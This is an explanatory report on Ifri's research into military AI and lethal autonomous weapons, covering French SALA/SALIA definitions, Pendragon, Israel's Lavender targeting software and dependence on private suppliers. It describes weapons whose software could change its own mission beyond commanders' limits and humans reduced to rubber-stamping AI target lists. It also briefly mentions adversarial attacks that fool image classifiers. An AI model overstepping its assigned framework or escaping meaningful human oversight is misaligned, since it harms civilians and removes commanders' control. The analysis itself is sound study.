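# Ifri's research on military artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapons

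## Ifri's work on military AI and how it defines autonomous weapons

The Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri) is an international affairs think tank in Paris. Thierry de Montbrial founded it in 1979 and is still its president, and Thomas Gomart is its director. Its researchers have written about military uses of artificial intelligence for more than a decade. Much of that work concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human taking part in the decision. Governments have debated these weapons since 2013, mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and have disagreed about the definition from the start. France uses a narrow definition, and Ifri's main paper on the subject uses much of the same reasoning.

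### Authors, publications and funding

Two of Ifri's centres research military AI. The Security Studies Center, under Élie Tenenbaum, covers defence in general and publishes the long papers of the Focus stratégique series. Ifri's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists military officers on the centre's team and records an October 2025 seminar on using AI to help strike targets of opportunity. The Center for Geopolitics of Technology began as a research programme in autumn 2020 and covers military and dual-use innovation, semiconductors, 5G and space.

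Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde joined Ifri's Security Studies Center in March 2020 to work on military technology and arms control, and has directed Ifri's technology centre since February 2024, according to her Ifri biography. She signed her earlier papers Laure de Rochegonde. Jean-Christophe Noël, an associate fellow, is a former fighter pilot who left the French air force as a colonel in 2017, according to his profile on nonproliferation.eu. Amélie Férey headed the Security Studies Center's Defence Research Unit when she and de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote *From Ukraine to Gaza* (2024). Julien Nocetti divides his time between the technology centre and Ifri's Russia/Eurasia Center.

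The table lists the main publications since 2018. Most of the dates come from Ifri's *Weapons and Defense Technology* and *Artificial Intelligence* pages.

| Date | Author | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Noël | *Intelligence artificielle : vers une nouvelle révolution militaire ?*, on whether AI amounts to a military revolution |
| May 2022 | de Rochegonde | *Deus ex machina*, on autonomy in weapon systems |
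| 2024 | de Roucy-Rochegonde | *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a book on AI and the control of war |
| September 2024 | Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde | *From Ukraine to Gaza*, on AI in two current wars |
| June 2025 | Vincent Tourret | *Désigne, détruit, domine*, on the mass use of drones |
| October 2025 | Férey and Pierre Néron-Bancel | *Glaives de fer*, a military analysis of Israel's war in Gaza |
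| February 2026 | Tenenbaum and colleagues | *Mapping the MilTech War*, eight lessons from Ukraine |
| February 2026 | Alexandre Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde | *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*, on European defence innovation |
| June 2026 | Hew Strachan | *War and Technology*, on whether a military revolution is coming |
| September 2026 | de Roucy-Rochegonde | *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* |

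In December 2014, Ifri published *Terminator Ethics*, in which Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer asked whether states should ban "killer robots". He later sat on the committee that wrote the French definition.

Ifri says it "relies largely on private donors" and counts more than 90 partner companies and organisations in 2026. Its named donors include most of the large French and European arms makers: Airbus, ArianeGroup, Arquus, KNDS, MBDA, Naval Group, Safran and Thales. The list also includes state bodies, among them the SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defence and national security. The military sponsored the 2022 paper more directly, through the Observatoire des conflits futurs, a multi-year research contract that Ifri holds jointly with another think tank, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique. The staffs of the three French armed forces steer the contract.

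Ifri's 2018 ethics charter requires the board to rule on any funding whose size or origin might cast doubt on the institute's independence, and the 2022 paper includes the standard notice that its opinions are the author's own. Nothing suggests that a sponsor dictated a conclusion, but the officers whose staffs steered the contract were also the likely readers of its advice on French weapons, and some of its evidence comes from interviews with officers. This matters most for the paper's claims about what commanders would accept.

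### The loop and the continuum

These weapons are usually classified by where a person stands in the "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to firing at it. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves that attack, as with a remotely piloted drone. With a person on the loop, the system acts alone while an operator watches and can take back control at any moment. With a person out of the loop, nobody keeps any control.

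In *Deus ex machina*, De Rochegonde (2022) reserves "autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop. She calls all others heteronomous, meaning they follow rules that somebody else sets and can enforce. On this basis, she concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and would not exist in the near future.

De Rochegonde does not judge autonomy only by whether a human is in the loop. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea placed along the border with the North, can detect a target and open fire by itself, although by her account nobody had ever used it that way. She classes it as highly automated rather than autonomous because it cannot move or adapt to a new environment, even though no one would be approving its shots if it were left to fire by itself. Her criterion here comes from robotics, where a machine that travels from one point to another is automated, and is called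 autonomous only if it can also get around an obstacle and find its way again.

The two tests can give different results for the same weapon, which is one reason she prefers a continuum to separate categories. French doctrine treats each function of a weapon separately: navigation, observation, analysis of the situation, aiming, advice on firing, and the decision to fire. Each can be more or less automatic. Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, adds that no technical boundary separates "automated", "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" systems, since they all rest on ordinary computer programming.

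The killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 shows why the functions need to be considered separately. News media around the world reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had shot him. An investigation found that a human operator had fired a machine gun remotely, while AI software corrected the aim for the delay in the video link, the speed of his car and the recoil. The aiming was heavily automated, but a person made the decision to fire.

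Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy, turned the continuum into a scale of six levels, which de Rochegonde reproduces:

- L0: the operator does everything by remote control.
- L1: the system copies the operator's own movements and shots.
- L2: it picks its path and suggests possible targets, and the operator chooses among them.
- L3: it moves and acquires targets by itself, but needs permission to fire.
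- L4: it makes the firing decision, and a supervisor can switch it off.
- L5: it makes the firing decision, and nobody can stop it short of destroying it.

In 2019, Berthier judged that all military powers had mastered the techniques behind L0 to L2, and that the higher levels existed mostly in research demonstrators. His main exception was automatic target recognition in munitions.

The officers whom de Rochegonde interviewed insisted that commanders would always keep the authority to select and validate targets. Once a commander has authorised an attack, she writes, the weapon may pick one target over another within a predetermined group and may choose the point of impact. She regards this autonomy as very relative. Critics of such weapons would say that picking the target is what they want to regulate, and the official French definition has to either cover it or exclude it.

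### The French distinction between SALA and SALIA

In January 2020 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, asked her ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. The committee delivered it in April 2021. The French text, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), distinguishes the SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*), which France renounces, from the SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*), which it may use under conditions. The ministry's English edition, *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), calls them LAWS and PALWS.

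A SALA is a lethal weapon whose programming allows it to change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the framework that commanders have set. It can also compute a decision to act without commanders assessing the situation. A SALIA can do neither. Commanders first assess the situation, then assign it tasks on their own responsibility, within limits of time and space. Those tasks may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. A SALIA must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

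Simpler devices fall below both categories. A naval mine that detects a warship and explodes has one main sensor and one reaction, so the Defence Ethics Committee calls it automated.

The committee rejected SALAs because it believed they would break the chain of command, violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law, and go against the ethics of the military profession. It also rejected their manufacture and export, but not research, which it considered vital, partly so that France could defend itself against SALAs used by others.

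It set conditions for SALIAs. The command must give every mission a framework that fixes the target, the limits in space and time, and the rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may approve a new framework, no matter how urgent the situation, and one SALIA may not send another on a mission outside the original framework.

The committee acknowledged that it could not rule out that a weapon which overstepped its specifications might, in exceptional cases, bring an advantage that a commander would accept. The line between the categories therefore has to rest on technical safeguards, testing and certification rather than on users behaving well. According to a footnote, some experts think a weapon that modifies its own programming is a contradiction in terms, because a human would have had to program that ability too, and if they are right, the SALA category is close to empty.

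### An armed drone, function by function

A hypothetical drone, automated one function at a time, shows where each category begins and ends. It starts out like the American Reaper, which a crew flies, aims and fires over a data link. At that stage it is neither a SALA nor a SALIA, because the Defence Ethics Committee excluded remotely operated weapons from its opinion.

With navigation automated, the drone follows a route and computes its own detour around a storm. A roboticist would call that function autonomous, but it doesn't kill anyone, and the drone's category stays the same. The category also stays the same when observation is automated and the camera scans the ground and marks moving objects without prompting. Automating analysis is more serious because the software now classifies one of those objects as an enemy rocket launcher, and the committee counts identification and classification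 among the critical functions. But the result still goes to an operator. The software then keeps its aim on the launcher, recommends a shot and waits for the operator. As long as a human makes the critical decision, the committee treats all this as decision support, and the drone is an automated weapon with a person in the loop.

A weapon system is a SALIA if the decision to fire is delegated to it. For example, a commander might study the situation and order a drone to destroy any rocket launcher inside a ten-kilometre square between two and three in the afternoon. The drone then fires without further approval. An operator who is watching and can abort is "on the loop".

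If jamming cuts the link to the drone, nobody can approve or stop the shot. The human is then out of the loop, which makes the drone autonomous in de Rochegonde's terms. Under French doctrine it can still be a SALIA, because the definition of a "semi-autonomous" system, which the Defence Ethics Committee reprints, allows for a broken link if the weapon keeps strictly to the last framework it received.

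The drone becomes a SALA when its software can change the order it was given. For example, if the square is empty, the program might extend the search into the next valley or add supply trucks to the list of targets without a commander assessing the new situation. The six functions are no more automatic than before, but they no longer operate within a fixed limit. The definition depends on what the programming permits, so a drone with this ability is a SALA even when it stays inside the square.

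### What a ban would cover

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", according to a draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). This includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so it includes the drone in the example if it can fire inside the square without further approval. The Defence Ethics Committee acknowledged in an appendix that the Red Cross would call autonomous some systems that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous, and that the difference matters for certain weapons already in service.

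In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) named some existing weapons that could count as SALIAs. They include the American drone ship Sea Hunter and two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area before diving on a target. A treaty banning autonomous weapons as France defines them would cover none of these, while one using the Red Cross definition could cover any that attack without a human choosing the target.

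Jeangène Vilmer himself raised the objection that France has given up something nobody wanted, and he called it legitimate. A 2020 report for the French National Assembly had already found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon held no operational interest for the armed forces. He answered that the committee wanted rigour, because people treat "autonomous" as a yes-or-no property when autonomy comes by degrees. He also argued that a separate category directs attention to the weapons that armies will really buy, whose legitimacy still depends on meeting the conditions.

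That is a fair account of the committee's motives, but it does not answer the objection. Alongside its definition, the opinion sets out six guiding principles, one of which is that any future ban on SALAs, in French or international law, should not extend to SALIAs that remain under human command.

French definitions also vary. In the 2020 report, two deputies defined a SALA as a weapon able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The drone in its square would arguably qualify. EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a later report from a Paris business school, cites the committee's opinion but describes SALAs as weapons that select and engage targets without "sufficient" human intervention. Under that wording, whether a weapon is a SALA depends on how much intervention counts as sufficient.

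Software that finds targets for human operators falls outside all these definitions, because a human still gives the order. The Defence Ethics Committee treated such decision-support systems as a separate subject in 2021, and took up military AI more broadly in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). By then, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde were warning that AI had cut the time operators have for a firing decision to a few seconds. A ban on SALAs would not address that problem, even if it used the Red Cross definition.

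## The case for building autonomy into French weapons

France has renounced weapons that can change their own orders, but it has kept the right to build weapons that choose and strike targets within limits set by a commander. Two papers in Ifri's Focus stratégique series argue for using that right. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Noël (2018) examined what AI does for armed forces in general. In *Deus ex machina*, de Rochegonde (2022) drew on Noël's work to advise the French forces.

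### Whether AI is a military revolution

Noël begins by distinguishing weak AI, which does one narrow task well, from strong AI, which would match people at everything. All the military AI of 2018 was weak. Following the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, he treats it as an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to the tank. On this view, AI changes the speed and cost of jobs that armies already do, and nobody should expect a single new machine to dominate the battlefield.

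In 2011 the US Air Force's drones recorded 325,000 hours of video, which one analyst would need 37 years to watch without a break. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to sort such footage automatically. When American forces began using the software against Islamic State, it recognised the people, vehicles or buildings it was meant to find in 80% of cases. Other programs predict engine failures from temperature and pressure readings, or check a warship's networks for intrusions. By April 2018 the Pentagon counted 592 projects that used some form of AI.

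According to Noël, the main military gain from autonomy is tempo. Officers often describe combat as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has finished reacting. In simulated dogfights in October 2015, a program called ALPHA beat a veteran fighter pilot every time, and it kept winning later when researchers made its virtual aircraft slower and gave it worse sensors and weapons. It could examine tactical options 250 times faster than a human opponent, on a computer that cost 35 dollars. Noël adds that nobody had yet shown this superiority outside a simulator.

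He expected the gain in tempo to favour the attacker, so much that Clausewitz's maxim about defence being the stronger form of war might stop being true. The war in Ukraine is some evidence against that forecast, because the front moved slowly between 2023 and 2025 even though both armies used drones on a huge scale. But human pilots flew most of those drones, so the war is only a partial test.

Overall, Noël argues that weak AI will amplify what armies have been doing since the 1990s, when they invested in networks and precision weapons, but will probably not revolutionise war. He hypothesises that strong AI might go further and change war's nature. If machines planned better than generals, the commander's judgement and courage would matter less and less, and operators would merely check that events followed the politicians' wishes.

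Noël also gives a reason not to hurry. The American scholar Stephen Biddle argued in the 1990s that well-trained troops with slightly older equipment beat badly trained troops with the newest. Money for data storage, networks and software has to come from other spending, and Noël calls heavy investment in AI a bet.

### What autonomy offers the French forces

De Rochegonde is more convinced that France has to bet on autonomy, and jamming is her best argument. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link and usually on satellite navigation. An enemy who jams both can stop it, as the fighting in Ukraine had already shown in 2014, but a drone that can navigate and finish its task alone can keep going. This argument has grown stronger since she made it. In January 2025 Bertrand Rondepierre, who directs the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, told deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost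 permanent and that every aerial vehicle France deploys will need autonomy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025).

Speed is another reason, because a person may have no time to approve each shot against a salvo of very fast missiles or a swarm of drones. Armed forces have long let weapons fire without such approval to defend against projectiles. The American naval system Aegis, which dates from the 1980s, has modes in which it engages incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Trophy does the same to protect tanks. De Rochegonde applies this reasoning to offensive operations, arguing that if an opponent's weapons react faster than people can, commanders will have to delegate some reactions to their own weapons.

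Autonomy could also restore mass to armies that have shrunk. One operator can direct many machines, and Western publics tolerate the loss of a robot better than the loss of a soldier. In the spring of 2021, the Israeli army used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and engage members of Hamas, and the unit's commander claimed more than thirty successful operations. De Rochegonde notes that trials have shown automated systems to be expensive to maintain, although manufacturers present them as cheap, and that the savings are clearer in training.

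The moral argument for autonomy starts from the fact that soldiers without autonomous weapons also break the law of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin therefore proposed that using an autonomous weapon is acceptable if it errs no more often than a person would in the same situation. The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further and argued that armies have a duty to use technology that spares their soldiers and complies with the law better than people do. The argument depends on knowing the error rates in real combat, and de Rochegonde supplies none. She is not persuaded that autonomy would make wars easier to start. She notes that critics said the same about armed drones, and in her view events did not confirm a radical change.

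In one of her bolder suggestions, she writes that the future Franco-German tank could set up fully automated anti-infantry turrets in hostile territory, modelled on the South Korean SGR-A1, to eliminate any intruder within a safety radius. She adds that users would need to know the surroundings very well to ensure that no civilians or wounded soldiers were within it. French doctrine might well permit such a turret, since a commander would set its location and task. But it would fire at people without anyone approving the shot, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general message that public fears about these weapons come from science fiction.

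### The weaknesses she concedes

Any autonomous weapon is an information system, so it gives an attacker a way in. De Rochegonde cites Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear site, which showed how electronic warfare and hacking were converging. An enemy can also corrupt the software's training data or fool the weapon's sensors. Noël describes an experiment in which a sticker on a stop sign was enough to make a neural network identify it as a speed limit sign. In another, researchers altered an image's pixel values by 0.04%, and a program that had identified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence then identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

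A deeper problem is that researchers could not, in 2022, prove that a deep-learning program had all the properties its designers wanted, or explain how it reached a result. De Rochegonde concluded that image recognition based on deep learning was not yet reliable enough for a weapon, and that learning during a mission was too uncertain for a weapon's critical functions. She also described a "cliff effect", in which a slight change in the situation makes a system's behaviour deteriorate abruptly. Crews who are out of practice at doing the job themselves may then be unable to take over.

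Something similar happened in 2003 with ordinary software. Noël recounts that American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq ran programs derived from a system for the upper atmosphere, where there is very little traffic and almost anything that appears is a threat. In the busy lower atmosphere, a battery automatically shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then disconnected the automatic firing mode. Later, an officer told his crew to ready the launchers. The crew misunderstood and reconnected the fire-control computer, which was still set to automatic, and it immediately fired missiles that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

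Rondepierre told deputies that the engineers who build these systems know very precisely what effects the systems will have and can explain them. This claim is much stronger than either Ifri paper supports. He may have meant that engineers can specify and test a system's behaviour within set limits, which is a reasonable aim. If he meant that they can predict how a deep-learning system will respond to an input unlike anything in its training data, the panda example is a counterexample.

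The last weakness is proliferation. The technology is fairly cheap and getting cheaper, which helps weak states and armed groups catch up. Later events have supported this worry. Ten armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used them in attacks in 2025. The first figure measures access and the second measures use, and both include ordinary piloted drones, so neither is a count of autonomous weapons. But they show how quickly such groups adopt a military technology once it is for sale.

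De Rochegonde treats all these weaknesses as problems to solve, because other states do not accept France's ethical limits. A cornered or outnumbered adversary might use fully autonomous weapons to deny an area, much as armies use minefields. She therefore argues that France should have its own weapons with autonomous functions, and should strengthen its electronic and cyber warfare to neutralise the enemy's. Neutralising them is harder than it looks, given her argument about jamming, because cutting the radio link does little to a weapon designed to work without one. The defender has to attack its sensors, navigation or software instead.

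### The race and the "fast follower"

In 2022 de Rochegonde saw an arms race with three "champions". She compares them using the figures below, which she credits to a 2019 article by Justin Haner and Denise Garcia.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military budget, 2022 | $768 billion | $209 billion | $65 billion |
| Investment in drones, 2018–2021 | $17.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
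| AI companies | 2,028 | 1,011 | 17 |
| AI publications, 1997–2017 | 369,588 | 327,034 | 52,175 |
| AI patents, to March 2019 | 279,145 | 66,508 | 69,158 |

The patent row should be read with caution because it puts Russia, which has 17 AI companies, ahead of China. The other rows fit her description. The United States leads because its universities, technology firms and military work closely together, and since 2012 a Pentagon directive has allowed even fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. China can order its private companies to cooperate with the army and has enormous amounts of civilian data, but it lacks combat experience and skilled staff. Russia has little private innovation but makes up for it by testing prototypes in war, notably in Syria.

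Her figures show that much of this had only been announced. She counts about ten thousand models with some autonomy in the air, a few thousand at sea and a thousand on land. Autonomy is easiest in the air, where there are few obstacles or bystanders. She estimates that fewer than one in five land models gets past the demonstrator stage, and elsewhere it may be one in ten. She gives no source for the counts, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

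France belongs to a second group with Israel, Turkey, South Korea, the United Kingdom and others. De Rochegonde thinks it cannot win the race and should aim to be the best "fast follower", meaning the quickest after the three leaders to put autonomous functions into its weapons. She sets out four lines of effort:

- Research: bring the armed forces closer to universities and start-ups, and keep promising French companies out of foreign hands. None of the projects that France's four interdisciplinary AI institutes had funded through their calls concerned defence.
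- The forces themselves: update the 2018 joint concept on AI and automated systems, retrain soldiers, and design weapons whose level of autonomy operators can turn down.
- Trust: make algorithms easier to explain, secure communications, keep to the ethical limits and stop using words like "autonomous" that frighten people.
- Europe: pool data and money, since France alone has too little of either.

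This programme faces two difficulties. First, de Rochegonde says that advances in autonomy build on one another and so reward whoever moves first, in which case a follower may fall further behind each year. Second, she wants autonomy at the heart of projects under the European Defence Fund but notes that the 2019 agreement on that fund excluded autonomous weapons on principle. The French distinction between SALA and SALIA would get round the exclusion if other Europeans accepted it. She writes openly that by making the SALA a bogeyman, France can bypass the "ethical blockages" and take part in the race.

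### What France has built since 2019

The ministry had begun working on AI before she wrote. In March 2018 the minister, Florence Parly, announced that AI spending would rise to €100 million a year, with some fifty additional experts. The defence AI strategy of September 2019 said that France and the other second-rank countries had certain strengths but no critical mass, and that France was bad at turning basic research into industrial products. The armed forces had also made little progress. In the summer of 2019 the head of the navy said that he had fifty drones, none of them operational, and expected to have about 1,200 by 2030.

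The main institutional response is AMIAD, which the ministry created on 1 May 2024 and placed directly under the minister. Its job is to build AI for the ministry's offices, for intelligence and planning, and for weapons that have to react in real time, such as missiles. It had 105 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed for 300 experts in 2026. Rondepierre, who came from Google DeepMind, wanted about a tenth of them to be soldiers on postings of two or three years. At his hearing before the Assemblée nationale, the committee's chair said defence AI would receive more than €2 billion up to 2030. That figure is not the agency's budget, because the procurement directorate still runs many of the programmes. The agency's first products were modest: a chatbot for the ministry and an anti-drone gun with computer-assisted aiming.

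Pendragon is much more ambitious. *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, a Ministère des Armées press note about a visit to AMIAD, presents it as the French army's first autonomous robotic unit, with 75 drones and ground robots that will coordinate among themselves to reach a military objective. The programme for the visit included a demonstration of automatic identification and firing inside the agency's flight cage. *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, cites the magazine *Le Point* as reporting that the unit will have 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones, some armed, which a few soldiers will direct through an AI command system. Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* reports that trials of Hermione, one of the ground robots, began at Saint-Cyr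 Coëtquidan on 14 January 2026.

One experimental unit is not enough to make France a fast follower. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), three senators who examined the question for the French Senate, concluded in July 2026 that France was not ready for a war of robots and called for robotisation to become the backbone of its forces. They pointed to President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026 that Ukraine had, for the first time, won a fight using only robotic systems. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale to the updated military spending plan contained a similar complaint, that the plan mentioned Pendragon but did not list combat robots among its priorities.

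Doctrine has also lagged behind. Rondepierre assured deputies that the ministry already had a clear doctrine and principles. EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, which discusses Pendragon, nonetheless recommends that France formalise a doctrine for ground combat robots, with meaningful human control over the decision to fire. France does not appear to have published one in 2025 or 2026.

### Whether Pendragon fits the French rules

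Pendragon is a SALIA rather than a SALA if its robots fire only within limits that an officer has set, even though the ministry's description uses the word "autonomous". Rondepierre described this arrangement to the deputies, saying that a commander can validate each decision to fire or give the machine a clear order in advance about the conditions for firing, which is the only option once jamming has cut the link.

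Coordination is harder to reconcile with French policy. The Defence Ethics Committee's conditions for SALIAs forbid command software from sending an armed drone after an enemy vehicle that a reconnaissance drone has spotted just outside the permitted area. Yet the reason for connecting 75 machines to an AI command system is to reassign them as the situation changes. Pendragon complies with the policy only if its software must stop and request permission whenever a better plan would exceed the limits. Such requests are hardest to make under jamming, which was the reason for giving the machines autonomy.

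### The 2022 forecast

De Rochegonde wrote that fully autonomous weapons were neither wanted nor possible at the time. She was inconsistent about their future, writing in her summary that they could soon arrive on the battlefield but in a later passage that they were unlikely to be technically or industrially feasible by 2040.

In June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. If so, the killings came only two years after her paper. Many news media had reported a similar case in 2021, saying that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions had autonomously attacked troops in Libya, but she found nothing in the UN report behind the story to show that the munitions had acted without human intervention, or even that they had hit anyone. The Ukrainian claim deserves the same caution, because a manufacturer has an interest in making it. But it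 is more direct evidence than the Libyan story, which rested on journalists' reading of a few lines in a report.

Even a proven case might not refute her under the French definition, which counts a drone that strikes without human approval as a SALIA if it keeps to its orders. By her own test, that drone is autonomous because the human is out of the loop. The forecast that autonomous weapons were far off looks doubtful if autonomy means killing without human approval, but still looks sound if it means a weapon that changes its own mission. Her doubt about image recognition is also weaker now that AMIAD stages demonstrations of automatic identification and firing, although these take place in a flight cage, a much easier setting than a battlefield.

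### Dependence on private suppliers

An army that relies on AI also relies on whoever supplies it. Julien Nocetti draws this lesson from Ukraine in *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026), an interview on the website of Ifri's journal, Politique étrangère. Microsoft blocked cyberattacks on Ukrainian networks from February 2022 and helped move government data to servers elsewhere in Europe. SpaceX provided Starlink, the satellite network that Ukrainian military communications came to depend on. No state had ordered the companies to help, and none could be sure that they would continue. SpaceX's power to restrict Starlink over the battlefield may have affected Ukrainian operations without any clear government mandate.

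Nocetti distinguishes this from privatised war. Private military companies supply fighters under contract, while these firms supply infrastructure that an army cannot fight without, which gives them a de facto veto. He wants contracts that guarantee continuity of service, a record of every decision to grant or cut access, and political authorisation before any company can switch off a critical system in wartime.

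The United States has faced the same problem. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In this case the supplier was defending a limit on autonomy that the French government also claims to hold. People who welcome Anthropic's limit but dislike SpaceX's are judging how each company used its power, and that doesn't settle whether private companies should have it. De Rochegonde discussed an early example, the 2018 staff protest that made Google leave Project Maven, but she treated it mainly as a cultural obstacle to recruiting engineers.

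Autonomy can reduce this dependence, because a drone that can finish its mission without a link is less exposed to a company that controls the satellites. But the drone also needs onboard processors and trained models, which makes its user dependent on their suppliers. AMIAD's answer is to bring skills back into the ministry, audit outside software, and work with the French company Mistral AI, so that France could carry on if foreign developers stopped releasing their models openly. France still relies on American companies for hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is supplying the ministry's classified supercomputer together with Orange, and Rondepierre told deputies that Nvidia has a near-monopoly on graphics processors and that France has to buy from it.

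## The case that AI weakens human control of war

De Roucy-Rochegonde's 2022 paper was mostly about weapons that might act without their operators, but by 2024 she was more worried about operators who approve whatever the software proposes. In *From Ukraine to Gaza*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, because that person may lack the time and information to disagree. In September 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde went further and concluded that AI is changing the nature of war.

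### Lavender and the 20-second check

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde write that Ukraine and Israel use AI for opposite purposes. Ukraine has fewer soldiers and weapons than Russia and tries to compensate with better technology. Its software combines satellite images, drone video, ground photographs and social media posts to locate Russian units. Skykit, a mobile intelligence centre built with software from the American company Palantir, can draw up strike plans that troops carry out without contacting the chain of command.

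Israel was already far stronger than Hamas and used AI to find targets faster. A program called Habsora picks out buildings that may have a military use. Lavender picks out people, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when one of those people comes home, even though civilians may be there too.

Lavender estimates the likelihood that someone in Gaza belongs to an armed group. It compares that person's communications with those of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad and checks for signs such as frequent changes of phone number. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in the magazine +972 (Abraham 2024, *‘Lavender’*), and much of what outsiders know about it comes from his article. According to researchers at Utrecht University, he relied on six intelligence officers, and the system had marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak.

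Abraham reports, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had listed someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people were often only a "rubber stamp", and that a check normally took about 20 seconds, just long enough to make sure the target was male.

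Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde identify three errors. First, the data did not separate militants from everyone else, since journalists and human rights activists also change phones often, and displaced families used whatever phones they could find. Some people came under suspicion because they shared a name or a WhatsApp group with a militant. Second, officers trusted the software too much, under heavy pressure to retaliate after the attack of 7 October 2023. Third, the software made a targeting doctrine that allowed a large amount of "collateral damage" appear rational.

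If the reported 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though this is not a count of people killed. A reviewer who only confirms that the target is male would catch almost none of these errors, because a man who shares a militant's name would pass the check.

Israel rejects this account. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. That reply is compatible with most of what Abraham reported. His sources did not deny that a person authorised each bombing, but complained that the authorisation meant little.

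The 20-second figure comes from testimony and is not a measured average. Meron Rapoport, the editor of +972's sister publication Local Call, said in an interview that the check took no more than 20 seconds "in some cases". De Roucy-Rochegonde's 2026 article puts the time at a few tens of seconds. Nobody has published the army's records of how long reviews took or how often officers rejected a name.

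Lavender is also an imperfect example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. An officer may skip the check out of trust in the software or because commanders have said it is unnecessary, and Abraham's sources describe a good deal of the second. Training officers to be more sceptical would not help much if their orders were to approve the list quickly.

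Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde conclude from experience in both Ukraine and Gaza that having a human in the loop is not enough. The evidence from Gaza supports this, even though review times are uncertain. There is much less evidence from Ukraine. With Skykit, troops can strike without consulting their superiors, but the article describes no Ukrainian case in which human review failed.

They also conclude that AI has led armies to use force on a much wider scale by making targets quicker and cheaper to find, and that its military use urgently needs regulation. AI probably helped Israel find more targets. But the army also chose how many civilian deaths to accept, and a stricter limit would have ruled out many strikes regardless of how many targets were found.

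### The 2024 book

In the same year de Roucy-Rochegonde published *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle: Quand les machines prennent les armes* (the subtitle means "when machines take up arms"). According to its summary (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024), the book studies robots that can use force on their own. It examines whether people can fully control these weapons, whether the weapons are compatible with the law of war, and how they affect their users, the adversaries who face them, and the bond between a state and its citizens. Her 2026 article focuses on the effects on users and covers decision-support software as well as robots.

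### The view that war's nature stays the same

In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), de Roucy-Rochegonde first sets out the case against her own conclusion. That case starts from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that the nature of war never changes. For him, war is an act of violence that serves a political purpose, and "friction", meaning everything that goes wrong in practice, always disrupts it. War combines the passions of the people, the reason of political leaders, and what Clausewitz called the "free activity of the soul", the commander's ability to seize an opportunity amid chance and danger. On this view, AI changes only war's character, meaning the forms it takes in each period, as gunpowder and the tank did.

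Current wars have much in common with older ones. Soldiers in Ukraine fight over trenches metre by metre, and the strip along the front where drones threaten anyone who moves resembles the no man's land of 1916. The bombing of Gaza recalls the raids on Dresden and Tokyo in its scale and in its aim of breaking the enemy's will. The American strategist Peter Singer warns against taking comfort in these parallels, because both sides in the Spanish Civil War dug trenches even as tanks and aircraft were beginning to change warfare. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that the similarity between wars with and without AI may instead mean that AI is less powerful than people think.

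The race to decide faster has precedents in the field telegraph, aerial reconnaissance and radar. Weapons have moved fighters further from their targets since the bow replaced the sling. In 1139 a church council tried to ban the crossbow as hateful to God. People later predicted that the machine gun would make attacks impossible and that nuclear weapons would make war obsolete, and they were wrong both times.

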